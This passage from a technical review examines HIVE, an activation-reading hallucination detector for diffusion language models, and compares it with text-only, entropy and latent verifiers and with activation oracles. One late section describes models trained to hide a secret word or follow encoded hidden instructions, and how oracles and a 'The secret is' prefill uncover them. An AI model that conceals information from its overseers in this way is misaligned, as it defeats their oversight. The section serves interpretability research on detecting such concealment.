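Unlike HIVE's verifier, the text-only verifier receives no prefix vectors and no list of steps and layers. Both start from the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct weights and learn from the same training questions and correctness labels, with the same LoRA settings and learning-rate schedule. Zhao and colleagues also pick both final checkpoints in the same way and compute both scores from the same two logits.

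| Target model and benchmark | AUROC, text only | AUROC, HIVE | Gain | AUPRC, text only | AUPRC, HIVE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, HotpotQA | 89.42 | 91.76 | +2.34 | 96.27 | 97.37 | +1.10 |
| Dream, NQOpenLike | 83.61 | 85.74 | +2.13 | 95.39 | 96.60 | +1.21 |
| Dream, TriviaQA | 88.54 | 92.36 | +3.82 | 91.75 | 95.37 | +3.62 |
| LLaDA, HotpotQA | 89.21 | 90.94 | +1.73 | 94.73 | 96.48 | +1.75 |
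| LLaDA, NQOpenLike | 81.11 | 85.71 | +4.60 | 94.05 | 96.95 | +2.90 |
| LLaDA, TriviaQA | 86.40 | 90.66 | +4.26 | 90.90 | 93.98 | +3.08 |
| Average | 86.38 | 89.53 | +3.15 | 93.85 | 96.12 | +2.28 |

For Dream on TriviaQA, the text-only verifier ranks the wrong answer above the correct one in 11.46% of pairs. HIVE does so in 7.64%, a third fewer. The smallest reduction in these errors is 13%, for Dream on NQOpenLike.

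Sampling error is too small to explain the gains on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but Dream's gain of 2.13 on NQOpenLike is less certain because that test set is much smaller. Variation between training runs is a larger unknown, because Zhao and colleagues ran each system only once. Still, all six settings showed a gain. If activations were useless, and the settings were independent and equally likely to show a gain or a loss, this would happen only once in 64 times. The results are therefore stronger evidence that activations help than of how much they help in any one setting.

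The two verifiers may also have different training targets. HIVE's verifier learns to name the error type and the suspect span as well as judge correctness. Zhao and colleagues say that the text-only verifier is trained on the same correctness labels, but they don't say whether it also learns the other two fields. If it doesn't, part of HIVE's gain could come from its more detailed training target. HIVE's accuracy does fall when the prefixes are shuffled, so the trained verifier depends at least partly on the vectors.

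AUROC and AUPRC are safer to compare here than measures that depend on a threshold. For Dream on TriviaQA, the text-only verifier has a balanced accuracy of 78.28% and accepts 74.62% of the correct answers, so it must catch 81.9% of the wrong ones. That implies an F1 of about 82.8, but the paper reports 84.25. HIVE's figures are consistent with each other. The text-only figures may come from more than one threshold. If so, HIVE's reported lead of 3.5 points in F1 could be too low.

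### Text alone and activations alone

Zhao and colleagues also tested each input separately for Dream on TriviaQA. The table also includes CCS, the probe that reads uncompressed activations averaged over the answer.

| Detector | Input | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without fine-tuning | Text | 76.39 | 84.11 |
| Selector probe | 16 compressed evidence units | 84.77 | 89.84 |
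| Text-only verifier | Text | 88.54 | 91.75 |
| CCS | Averaged full-length activations | 88.75 | 91.22 |
| HIVE | Text and 16 compressed evidence units | 92.36 | 95.37 |

Fine-tuning on text raises AUROC by 12.15 points, more than three times the 3.82 points that activations then add. From this training, the verifier could learn which kinds of question Dream tends to get wrong and what the judge accepts as correct. For example, it might learn that answers to questions about obscure films are often wrong. It can't have learned the answers to the test questions directly, because those questions are not in the training data. Dream's activations probably contain some of the same information that the verifier learns from text, which would leave less for them to add.

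The selector probe understates how informative activations are. CCS reaches 88.75 without the text-only verifier's world knowledge, and its 0.21-point lead over that verifier is within sampling error, so activations alone are about as useful as text alone on this benchmark. HIVE beats the better of CCS and the text-only verifier by 1.73 to 4.26 points in every setting, which suggests that activations and text help detect partly different errors.

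### The other baselines

Zhao and colleagues compare HIVE with eight established detectors, including semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among sampled answers, and the CCS (contrast-consistent search) probe. Chang, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed TraceDet for diffusion language models. It learns which denoising steps best predict an error and classifies the answer from those steps. The table gives the AUROC of these three detectors.

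| Detector | Dream, HotpotQA | Dream, NQOpenLike | Dream, TriviaQA | LLaDA, HotpotQA | LLaDA, NQOpenLike | LLaDA, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 81.84 | 72.17 | 81.92 | 78.00 | 81.24 | 80.98 |
| CCS | 89.60 | 81.31 | 88.75 | 87.79 | 81.46 | 84.33 |
| TraceDet | 87.40 | 79.47 | 83.44 | 86.05 | 77.68 | 80.07 |

CCS scores highest of the eight in all six settings. It averages 85.54, less than a point below the text-only verifier, which it narrowly beats in three.

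However, HIVE's version of CCS probably differs from the original. The original uses no labels. It looks for a direction in the activations that separates true from false by requiring consistent judgments on contrasting statements. HIVE's version reads one averaged vector per answer, and the paper mentions no contrasting statements, so this version is probably an ordinary probe trained on labels. That would help explain its high scores. With the same two target models, Chang and colleagues report an AUROC of only 50.3 to 57.1 for CCS on TriviaQA. *TDGNet* (2026), which describes a detector built on attention patterns, reports 54 for LLaDA.

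HIVE's version of TraceDet also differs from the original, which uses the entropy of the target model's token predictions at each step. Zhao and colleagues instead give TraceDet compressed activations from the last eight steps, averaged over all layers. Each layer has its own random projection matrix, so the average combines coordinates with unrelated meanings. HIVE's lead of 4 to 11 points over this version is therefore weak evidence that HIVE would beat the original.

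### The missing control: combining two scores

The simplest way to use both text and activations is to run a text-only verifier and a probe separately and combine their scores. For example, a logistic regression could compute

combined score = σ(a × text logit + b × probe logit + c).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constants a, b and c could be fitted on the 6,987 validation answers for TriviaQA, without retraining either detector. Zhao and colleagues don't report this test. Without it, the gain may show that activations are useful but can't be credited to the prefix interface.

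A rough calculation shows that the result could go either way. Suppose each detector's scores follow a normal distribution among the wrong answers and another, equally wide, among the correct ones. Each AUROC then corresponds to a separation z, with AUROC = Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two scores are jointly normal, the best weighted sum has

z² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2r × z₁z₂) ÷ (1 − r²),

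where r is the correlation between the two scores within each group of answers. For Dream on TriviaQA, z is 1.20 for the text-only verifier, 1.21 for CCS and 1.03 for the selector probe.

| Correlation r | Estimated AUROC, text + selector probe | Estimated AUROC, text + CCS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.3 | 95.6 |
| 0.2 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| 0.4 | 91.0 | 92.6 |
| 0.6 | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| 0.8 | 88.6 | 89.9 |

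Under these assumptions, combining the text-only verifier with CCS would match HIVE's AUROC of 92.36 if their scores had a correlation of about 0.43. Combining it with the selector probe would match HIVE at a correlation of about 0.23. These correlations are probably positive, because difficult questions should raise both scores, but their sizes are unknown.

The selector probe is better for testing the interface, since it reads the same 16 units as HIVE, while CCS is better for finding the most accurate detector. If HIVE clearly beat both combinations, that would suggest the verifier benefits from reading the vectors together with the text. For "Leda (or Leta)", the verifier could in principle ignore Dream's uncertainty about the spelling and still respond to uncertainty about the name. A weighted sum can't make that distinction, because it gives the probe's score the same weight for every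 answer.

### Transfer to new questions

Labels are often unavailable for the questions a detector will face in use, so Zhao and colleagues trained both systems for Dream on TriviaQA and tested them unchanged on the other two benchmarks. The table compares their AUROC with that of versions trained on the benchmark being tested.

| System | HotpotQA | NQOpenLike |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only verifier, trained on TriviaQA | 82.47 | 75.68 |
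| HIVE, trained on TriviaQA | 85.32 | 80.78 |
| Text-only verifier, trained on the new benchmark | 89.42 | 83.61 |
| HIVE, trained on the new benchmark | 91.76 | 85.74 |

After transfer, activations add 2.85 points on HotpotQA and 5.10 on NQOpenLike, compared with 2.34 and 2.13 when both systems train on the benchmark they are tested on. On NQOpenLike, the text-only verifier scores 7.93 points lower after transfer than when trained on that benchmark, while HIVE scores 4.96 lower. Signs of error in Dream's activations may therefore transfer better than the cues a verifier learns from text. This evidence is weak because the difference is clear only on NQOpenLike, which has the smallest test set.

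Training on the new questions still matters more than access to activations. On both benchmarks, a text-only verifier trained on the new questions beats a transferred HIVE. On HotpotQA, the transferred text-only verifier is only slightly better than semantic entropy, which scores 81.84 without training.

Other trained detectors also do worse on new datasets. *DeMTS* reports an average AUROC of about 87 when its detector is trained and tested on the same benchmark, but 73.5 when it is tested on a different one. Some of those tests switch from open questions to multiple choice, a larger change than HIVE's. The detector in *TDGNet*, trained on LLaDA's TriviaQA answers, falls from 72 on TriviaQA to 57 on HotpotQA.

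Zhao and colleagues did not test transfer between target models. A HIVE system trained for Dream could not use LLaDA's evidence without retraining, because the two models have different activations, numbers of layers and projection matrices. A text-only verifier can judge any model's answers, although it may have learned patterns specific to one target's answers.

### Could token probabilities do the same job?

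HIVE needs access to the target model's hidden states, but several other detectors for diffusion models work mainly from the entropy of the target model's token predictions. If entropy added as much to the text as activations do, a checker would need only the text and the model's output probabilities.

*TRE* describes the simplest of these detectors. It adds up the entropy of each token at the moment the model fills it in, giving more weight to later steps:

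score = Σ (t/T) × (total entropy of the tokens filled in at step t),

where T is the number of steps. A token with an entropy of 2 that the model fills in at step 60 of 64 adds 1.88 to the score, while the same token at step 10 would add only 0.31.

*DynHD* (Qian, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents another detector, which learns how entropy normally develops during a correct answer to a given question and looks for deviations from that pattern. The next table lists published AUROC on TriviaQA. The ranges cover runs with 64 and 128 denoising steps.

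| Detector | Main evidence | Dream | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceDet, original version | Entropy at selected steps | 78.1–86.7 | 73.9–74.1 |
| DynHD | Entropy compared with its expected course | 84.5–87.2 | 86.2–86.6 |
| TRE | Entropy of tokens as the model fills them in | 83.9–84.8 | 82.2–86.5 |
| DeMTS | Entropy at every position and step | 87.7–88.9 | 89.1–89.8 |
| HIVE's text-only verifier | Text | 88.54 | 86.40 |
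| HIVE | Text and activations | 92.36 | 90.66 |

The experiments differ too much to rank the detectors by these figures. DeMTS and the original TraceDet used a different judge and only 200 test answers per benchmark. With so few answers, an AUROC in the high 80s has a standard error of more than two points. Even the same method can score very differently in two papers. For LLaDA on TriviaQA, semantic entropy reaches 67 to 69 in Chang and colleagues' experiments but 80.98 in HIVE's.

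None of the papers on entropy-based detectors includes a fine-tuned text-only verifier, so it is unclear how much entropy adds to the text. HIVE's text-only verifier scores in the same range as the best of these detectors. A useful control would combine that verifier's score with the TRE score, which requires no training or hidden states. If the combination matched HIVE, the hidden states would add little beyond the text and token probabilities.

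TRE's results also raise the question of whether HIVE records activations too late. When TRE used the average entropy at positions that LLaDA had already filled, its AUROC fell from 82.2 to 53.9 on TriviaQA, close to chance, but only from 85.6 to 84.0 on HotpotQA. HIVE records activations at changed positions one step late, when much of the uncertainty may already have disappeared from the output. The activations may still retain traces of it that entropy does not. Recording them one step earlier would show whether HIVE misses useful evidence.

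### How far the results extend

No one appears to have independently replicated HIVE's results yet. DeMTS, published in August 2026, cites HIVE but does not run it. Zhao and colleagues have released code, which should make replication easier.

HIVE's results all come from answers of at most 32 tokens, most of which depend on a single fact. A long answer can contain both correct and incorrect claims, and a single score would not show which are wrong. Both target models are diffusion models. An autoregressive model has no denoising steps, so HIVE would need a new definition of an evidence unit, perhaps with one unit for each token and layer.

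The gain from activations also depends on how much the verifier knows. HIVE's verifier has seven billion parameters and ranks Dream's trivia answers fairly poorly before fine-tuning. A more knowledgeable verifier could reject more wrong answers from the text alone, which would leave fewer errors to catch with activations. Researchers could measure this effect by repeating the matched comparison with such a verifier, or by giving both verifiers access to a search engine.

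## What does the method cost, and would a smaller verifier do?

HIVE takes longer to check an answer than Dream takes to write it. Zhao and colleagues timed the system on 100 TriviaQA test questions, one at a time, on a single H100 GPU with the models already loaded.

| Pipeline | Average time per answer | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Dream alone | 1,284 ms | 23.7 GB |
| Dream and the text-only verifier | 2,465 ms | 42.6 GB |
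| Full HIVE | 3,241 ms | 47.5 GB |

HIVE takes 31% more time and 12% more memory than the text-only pipeline. At these speeds, generating a million answers would take 357 GPU-hours. Generating and checking them would take 685 GPU-hours with the text-only pipeline and 900 with HIVE. Processing answers in batches should lower all three figures.

### Where the time goes

Dream takes 1,284 ms to run on its own. Recording its activations adds 126 ms, selecting the evidence adds 8 ms, and running the verifier adds 1,730 ms. The sum is 3,148 ms, which is 93 ms less than the measured total. Zhao and colleagues timed each part separately, and they attribute the difference to moving data and coordinating the parts. The parts' memory use adds up to 50.0 GB, more than the measured 47.5 GB, probably because the parts don't all peak at the same moment.

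Capture and selection take only 134 ms of the 776 ms that HIVE adds to the text-only pipeline. Most of the rest comes from the verifier, which takes roughly 550 ms longer than the text-only one. A likely cause is the list of step-layer pairs, at least 80 tokens that only HIVE's verifier has to write. The 16 prefix vectors probably add little time, because the verifier processes them only once.

The list has no effect on the score, because the verifier writes its decision first. A user who needs only the score could stop the verifier after the decision, which should save most of the 1,730 ms. If the text-only verifier stopped there too, the two pipelines' times would differ by little more than the time for capture. The text-only verifier also seems to write more than a verdict, since it takes 1,181 ms. This makes it less likely that HIVE is more accurate merely because its training target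 is more detailed.

Two seconds of checking is fast compared with semantic entropy, which needs ten sampled answers and would take Dream about 13 seconds if it generated them one by one. But target models are getting faster. At 1,500 tokens per second, DiffusionGemma writes a block of 256 tokens in 0.17 seconds, a tenth of the time HIVE's verifier needs to check a much shorter answer.

### Building HIVE for a new target model

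Zhao and colleagues estimate that each combination of target model and benchmark took 70 to 190 hours on one H100.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Generating answers, recording activations and labelling | 40–70 hours |
| Training the selector | 5–20 minutes |
| Exporting the selected evidence | About 1 minute |
| Training the prefix encoder and verifier | 20–90 hours |
| Evaluation | 10–30 hours |

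These ranges probably apply to the two larger benchmarks. At 1.41 seconds per answer, Dream takes about 27 hours to generate and record all 69,862 TriviaQA answers, but less than four hours for the 8,758 in NQOpenLike.

A text-only verifier requires most of the same work, since it also needs generated answers, labels and fine-tuning. Using activations adds about 10% to the generation time, a few minutes for the selector and, after compression, a modest amount of storage.

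The larger difference is that HIVE, unlike a text-only verifier, must be retrained before it can judge a new target model's answers. A developer could reuse the questions, the reference answers, the judge and Qwen's original weights, but would have to collect and label new answers and train a new selector, encoder and set of LoRA weights. Further fine-tuning of the same target model could also shift its activations, and Zhao and colleagues did not test how well HIVE works after such a shift.

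HIVE also needs access to the target model's internals. It attaches a small function called a hook to every layer, and the hook runs whenever that layer finishes its computation. Users therefore need the model's weights or a provider that runs the hooks for them. An interface that returns only text and token probabilities is not enough, so HIVE is mainly an option for developers checking their own models and for users of open-weight models.

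### LiLaVe: decision trees instead of a language model

The verifier accounts for more than half of HIVE's running time, so using a smaller one is the obvious way to reduce it. Several systems use smaller verifiers with autoregressive models that solve mathematics and science problems. Their scores can't be compared with HIVE's because the tasks and target models are different.

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) presents LiLaVe, which reads Llama 3.1 8B's activations at five layers for the last 16 tokens of a solution. For each of these 80 vectors, an XGBoost decision-tree classifier estimates how likely the solution is to be correct, and LiLaVe averages the estimates. Training uses 5,000 solutions per benchmark and takes 15 minutes on an ordinary processor.

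The table gives the AUROC of LiLaVe and several alternatives. The two language-model verifiers are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each fine-tuned on more than 250,000 examples generated by either Mistral or DeepSeek.

| Benchmark | LiLaVe | Token probabilities | Llama rates its own confidence | Verifier, Mistral data | Verifier, DeepSeek data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
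| GSM-Symbolic (GSM8K variants) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| GSM-Symbolic, harder version | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe does about as well as the better of the two large verifiers, but it has an advantage because it was trained on Llama's own solutions to similar problems, while the large verifiers were trained on other models' solutions. LiLaVe is less reliable on problems unlike those it was trained on. A version trained on GSM8K scores 0.84 on MATH, but one trained on MATH scores 0.72 on GSM8K and 0.53, close to chance, on linear equations.

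LiLaVe scored 1,319 solutions in 3.4 seconds on a laptop, while a language-model verifier took nearly 20 minutes on a GPU. This 350-fold difference excludes the time spent generating the solutions and extracting the activations. Piotrowski and colleagues expect at most a twofold speedup when generation is included, if the verifier and target model are similar in size. HIVE's pipeline would similarly run 2.3 times faster without its verifier, taking about 1,418 ms, but the selector's own probe is much less accurate.

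Piotrowski and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't need access to the generating model's activations. They ran Llama on solutions written by another model, Phi-3.5-mini, and applied the LiLaVe classifier built for Llama to the resulting activations. The average AUROC over the five benchmarks was 0.854, compared with 0.858 for a classifier that read Phi's own activations. This method works for any model's text, but it requires an extra pass through an eight-billion-parameter model. It is a form of text verification, because Llama's activations can reflect only what Llama computes from the solution.

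### CLUE: two averages and a distance

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier with no trained weights. At every layer, it subtracts the activation at the start of a model's reasoning from the activation at the end. It averages these differences over 10,000 correct solutions and, separately, over 10,000 wrong ones. It then classifies a new solution by which average its difference is closer to, using the mean distance over all layers.

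Suppose one layer has two numbers, and the average is (1, 0) for correct solutions and (0, 1) for wrong ones. A new solution at (0.8, 0.3) is 0.36 from the correct average and 1.06 from the wrong one, so CLUE accepts it. CLUE needs the 20,000 labelled solutions but no gradient descent.

On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, CLUE correctly classified 80.9% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, correctly classified 58.6% when judging only the final answers. The results were nearly equal for a stronger four-billion-parameter model, with 81.1% for CLUE and 80.1% for GPT-4o.

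CLUE can also select solutions before a vote. The smaller model wrote 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. A majority vote over all 64 answered 56.7% of the problems correctly. Voting over only the 16 that CLUE ranked highest raised this to 70.0%, a gain of just four problems.

The results are weaker on more varied questions. On a benchmark that includes physics, law and finance, CLUE correctly judged 60.4% of the smaller model's answers. Always choosing the more common class, which contained 2,737 of the 4,000 answers, would have been right 68.4% of the time. CLUE also helped little with models trained mainly to imitate worked solutions. Liang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which also gives feedback on wrong answers, separates right and wrong answers more clearly in the activations.

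### HSRM: a two-million-parameter ranker

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) trains a small network to choose among several solutions to the same problem. The network reads the last-layer activation at the end of each reasoning step, for example just before a blank line. A two-layer transformer turns this sequence of at most 100 vectors into one score. The network has 2 to 3.4 million parameters, depending on the target model.

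HSRM learns from pairs of one correct and one wrong solution, using the loss

log(1 + exp(−(score of correct − score of wrong))).

The loss is 0.31 when the correct solution scores one point higher than the incorrect one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Two correct solutions never form a pair, so the network doesn't have to rank one above the other.

Li and Zhu tested HSRM on four mathematics benchmarks with four sizes of Qwen3, using it to choose one of eight solutions to each problem. HSRM matched or beat EORM, a 55-million-parameter verifier that reads text, in 15 of the 16 settings. It also beat EORM in all six settings with Llama models, by 3.1 to 8.1 points. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on mathematical reasoning scored higher than HSRM on the harder benchmarks, especially AIME.

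However, much simpler rules come close to HSRM. Li and Zhu compared it with rules such as choosing the shortest solution or the one with the highest token probabilities, and it beat the best rule for each setting by an average of only 0.6 points. This comparison favours the rules, because a user wouldn't know in advance which would work best.

Li and Zhu also tested whether adding text helps, using the smallest Qwen3 model on GSM8K.

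| Input | Accuracy, best of eight | AUROC within each problem |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 82.23% | 0.519 |
| Activations from the last four layers | 86.86% | 0.724 |
| Text and activations | 86.23% | 0.707 |

In Li and Zhu's work, adding text to the activations brings no benefit, whereas in HIVE the combination beats either input alone. The difference is probably due to the models that read the text. Li and Zhu trained their text encoder from scratch, and with text alone its ranking was barely better than chance. HIVE's verifier starts with seven billion pretrained parameters, so it may already have learned facts that help it check an answer, such as who Hermione's mother was.

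### When reading activations saves time

For image generators, a verifier that reads activations can be faster than one that reads the finished picture. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri et al., 2026) uses SANA-Sprint, which generates a compressed version of the picture in a single step. A decoder then turns this into pixels. A standard verifier uses an image encoder to convert the pixels back into vectors and passes these to a small language model, which judges whether the picture matches the prompt.

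Verifier on Hidden States (VHS) takes the activations from layer 7 of the 20-layer generator. A small trained network converts them into inputs for the language model, much as HIVE's prefix encoder does. VHS can therefore judge a candidate without running the later layers, the decoder or the image encoder. Generating and checking one candidate takes 102 ms instead of 277 ms. Choosing the best of six takes 767 ms instead of 1,662 ms, and the 767 ms presumably includes the time to finish the winning picture.

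Bucciarelli and colleagues compared the two verifiers on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures match the requested objects, colours and positions. Each verifier could consider as many candidates as the time limit allowed.

| Time limit | Standard verifier | VHS |
|---|---|---|
| 550 ms | 75.4% (2 candidates) | 78.1% (4 candidates) |
| 1,100 ms | 78.8% (4 candidates) | 80.5% (9 candidates) |
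| 1,650 ms | 80.4% (6 candidates) | 80.9% (15 candidates) |

VHS does better because it has more pictures to choose from. When both verifiers choose from four pictures, the standard one scores slightly higher, at 78.8% compared with 78.1%. VHS's advantage also shrinks as the time limit grows. On a second generator, PixArt-α, VHS cut verification time from 145 to 76 ms, but at equal time limits the two verifiers' scores differed by no more than 0.7 points.

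HIVE has no such steps to skip, because Dream's answer is already text that the verifier can read directly, and HIVE checks nothing until the last denoising step. Using the activations therefore adds to the computation needed to generate and read the full answer. They could save time if HIVE read them earlier and abandoned poor answers. For example, stopping a run after 32 of Dream's 64 steps would save about half its generation time. HIVE would need new training for this, because it was trained only on the last eight steps.

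### When a language model is worth the cost

A small verifier is the better choice when the task is fixed, labelled answers from the same target model are available, and there are many candidates to check. HIVE would add about two minutes to check 64 answers one at a time, whereas LiLaVe's classifier could score 64 solutions in under a fifth of a second.

A language model is useful as a verifier when the error can't be detected from the activations alone, for example when Dream answers "Leda" with full confidence. For Dream on TriviaQA, HIVE's AUROC is 3.6 points higher than the best probe's, but HIVE takes about 1.8 seconds longer per answer. The extra time could be worthwhile if a missed error has serious consequences.

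There may be faster ways to combine the two sources. Adding the selector probe's score to the text-only verifier's would take about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with HIVE's 3.2. Running the probe on every answer and the language model only on uncertain ones would take about 2.0 seconds on average if a third of the answers needed the full check. Piotrowski and colleagues use LiLaVe in a similar way, generating more solutions for a vote only when the first one scores poorly. On the two benchmarks they report, this was more accurate than ordinary voting with the same number of solutions over a wide range of budgets.

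The other reason to use a language model is that the questions may vary. A probe works only for the question it was trained on, so finding out whether Dream had considered "Helen" would require new labels and a new classifier. A language model can take a new question as text, so one round of training could cover many questions. HIVE doesn't use this flexibility, because its verifier receives the same instruction for every answer.

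## How do other models answer open questions about activations?

A language model needs training on many different questions to answer open questions about activations, such as whether Dream had considered "Helen" before it wrote "Leda". Every training question needs a correct answer, but nobody can tell what an activation represents by reading its 3,584 numbers. Researchers have therefore created activations whose content they already know, or used training tasks that need no labels.

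### LatentQA: activations with known content

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) defined the task of answering open questions about activations and proposed a way to create training data for it. They place an instruction before a user's message, such as "Be a pirate" before "What color is the sky?", and record the target model's activations as it processes the text. Because they know the instruction, they know the answer to a question such as "How will the assistant speak?" A second language model, the decoder, learns to answer "Like a pirate" from the activations.

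The decoder could take a shortcut by recovering the words of the instruction from the activations at those words. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues keep only the activations from the user's message in part of the data. The word "pirate" does not occur in that message, but the positions in the message attend to the earlier instruction, so their activations still contain some information about it.

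The dataset has 16,732 examples. The instruction gives information in 8,703 of them, a goal in 4,670 and a persona in 3,359. OpenAI's o1 models wrote the instructions, the dialogues and the question-answer pairs. They also wrote the assistant's replies, because they followed the instructions more reliably than the target model did. An answer in the dataset therefore describes how a model that follows the instruction would behave, which may differ from what the target model was about to do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that training on activations without verified labels could teach the decoder to hallucinate.

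The decoder starts as a copy of the target model, which is Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the main experiments, and trains with LoRA. It receives activations from the target model's layer 15 in place of its own activations at layer 0, followed by the question. Training minimises

−log P(answer | activations, question).

Earlier methods such as Patchscopes insert activations into a copy of the model without training the copy to read them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, LatentQA uses fine-tuning to address the model's unfamiliarity with such inputs.

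Pan and colleagues tested the effect on simple facts. They took activations from a phrase such as "the World Cup winner Italy" and asked for a related fact, such as the country's currency.

| Fact | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 17.7% | 24.3% | 86.9% |
| A food's country | 5.1% | 36.2% | 68.9% |
| An athlete's position | 75.9% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
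| An athlete's sport | 53.8% | 28.9% | 90.4% |
| A product's company | 58.9% | 28.0% | 71.5% |
| A star's constellation | 17.5% | 24.6% | 39.2% |

The decoder beats the probe by 32 points on average, but the activations may not contain all these facts. The decoder is a copy of Llama and may already know that Italy uses the euro, so it might only have to recognise "Italy", while a probe starts without any such knowledge.

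A test with hidden personas is harder to pass in this way. Pan and colleagues told Llama to pretend to be one of 25 scientists, and gave the decoder activations from the user's messages only. GPT-4 read the whole dialogue, including Llama's replies, but the decoder's accuracy in identifying the scientist was 18.7 percentage points higher. In one dialogue, Llama's reply mentions a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. When asked for the scientist's most famous discovery, the decoder answered information theory, which fits only Shannon. On an easier list that mixed scientists with politicians and fictional characters, the decoder led by only 2.7 points.

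### How activation oracles take in vectors

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) extended this approach to a much wider range of questions. An activation oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each placeholder marks where one of the target model's activations goes.

The oracle processes the prompt normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder, it then adds the target model's activation v to its own activation h:

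h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The bars stand for a vector's length. The formula divides v by its own length and multiplies it by the length of h, so the two vectors are equally long before they are added. For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), the formula shrinks it to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). A v of (0, 2) would give the same sum.

This matching lets one oracle read activations from different layers, whose typical lengths vary. It also discards the original length, which might contain information about an error. Karvonen and colleagues at first replaced h completely, as Pan and colleagues had done. But during training, activations at the placeholders grew up to 100,000 times longer before they reached the injection point. Adding matched vectors to h instead of replacing it solved this.

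The layer at which the vectors are added matters for some models. With Llama-3.3-70B, adding them one layer earlier lowered performance by 1 to 11% on three tests. With two smaller models, the same change made no clear difference to the training loss.

An oracle doesn't need an encoder like HIVE's, because it starts as a copy of the target model and its activations have the same length. Each placeholder receives a complete, uncompressed activation. HIVE could try the same interface with Dream, whose activations are as long as those of HIVE's Qwen2.5-7B verifier. LLaDA's activations are longer, so they would still need a conversion.

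### One million training examples

Karvonen and colleagues combined three kinds of training task.

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which tokens came before or after these activations? | The text itself |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Seven existing labelled datasets |
| Hidden instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | Pan and colleagues' data |

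Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples. Half of the text comes from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. The oracle never has to predict tokens whose activations it receives. Half of the examples provide a single activation, and the rest provide a run of neighbouring ones.

In the classification task, two-thirds of the examples provide only one activation, taken from near the end of the text. Karvonen and colleagues chose this because an oracle that receives activations from a whole sentence can often reconstruct the sentence and classify that instead. Across all three tasks, equal shares of the activations come from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model's layers.

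Training took 10 hours on one H100 for Qwen3-8B and 12 hours for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.3-70B took 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports about 36 hours on one B200 for an oracle that reads Qwen3.6-27B. HIVE takes 70 to 190 H100-hours for each combination of target model and benchmark, whereas a single oracle can answer many questions.

The oracle and the target model can also share one set of weights in memory. Karvonen and colleagues record activations by switching off the LoRA additions, which turns the oracle back into the target model. They do this as needed during training, so they don't have to store any activations.

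Both the amount and the variety of training data matter. Karvonen and colleagues started with no training and added one task at a time, comparing the four resulting stages on 12 combinations of model and test. The full mixture gave the best result in ten combinations and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. To separate variety from quantity, they trained two Qwen3-8B oracles on 400,000 examples each. The one with 60% context prediction examples did better on most measures than the one trained only on classification and hidden instructions. An oracle trained on all one million examples did best overall.

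How much extra training data helps depends on the test. An oracle trained only on hidden instructions did about as well as the best earlier interpretability methods at uncovering secrets in Gemma and Llama models. Extra data helped more in PersonaQA, a test in which Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people. The prompt gave only a person's name, and the oracle had to state a fact such as their favourite food. For the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture.

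### Uncovering what a model has learned to hide

In their main tests, Karvonen and colleagues use models that other researchers fine-tuned to keep a secret. In the Taboo test, each of 20 Gemma models gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Karvonen and colleagues tell the target model to reveal the word, and it declines. They then give the oracle the activations from that exchange and ask it about the word.

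The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another test, where a Llama model follows an instruction hidden in encoded text, the oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. It also did better than the earlier methods at identifying the gender a model attributed to its user. The earlier methods used pipelines that researchers had tuned for each task. For the oracle, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions per task and used validation data to choose the better one.

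Methods that don't use activations were stronger baselines. The best one makes the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat that method on two of the three tests.

Another test used models fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle read the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, although it had never trained on such differences. An automated investigator used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning had changed. The guesses scored about 2 out of 5, which means they identified the subject but not the harmful intent. An earlier method that required tuning for each model scored about the same.

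These oracles were all trained only on activations from the original models, but they still worked on fine-tuned versions. HIVE's verifier might also keep working after modest changes to Dream, though HIVE depends on more specific inputs and hasn't been tested in a comparable way.

Karvonen and colleagues also informally tried a version of HIVE's task. Their oracle could identify hallucinations from a single activation, but asking a language model about the text also worked well. This fits HIVE's results, where the text-only verifier comes within a few points of the full system.

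### How to ask, and how far to trust the answer

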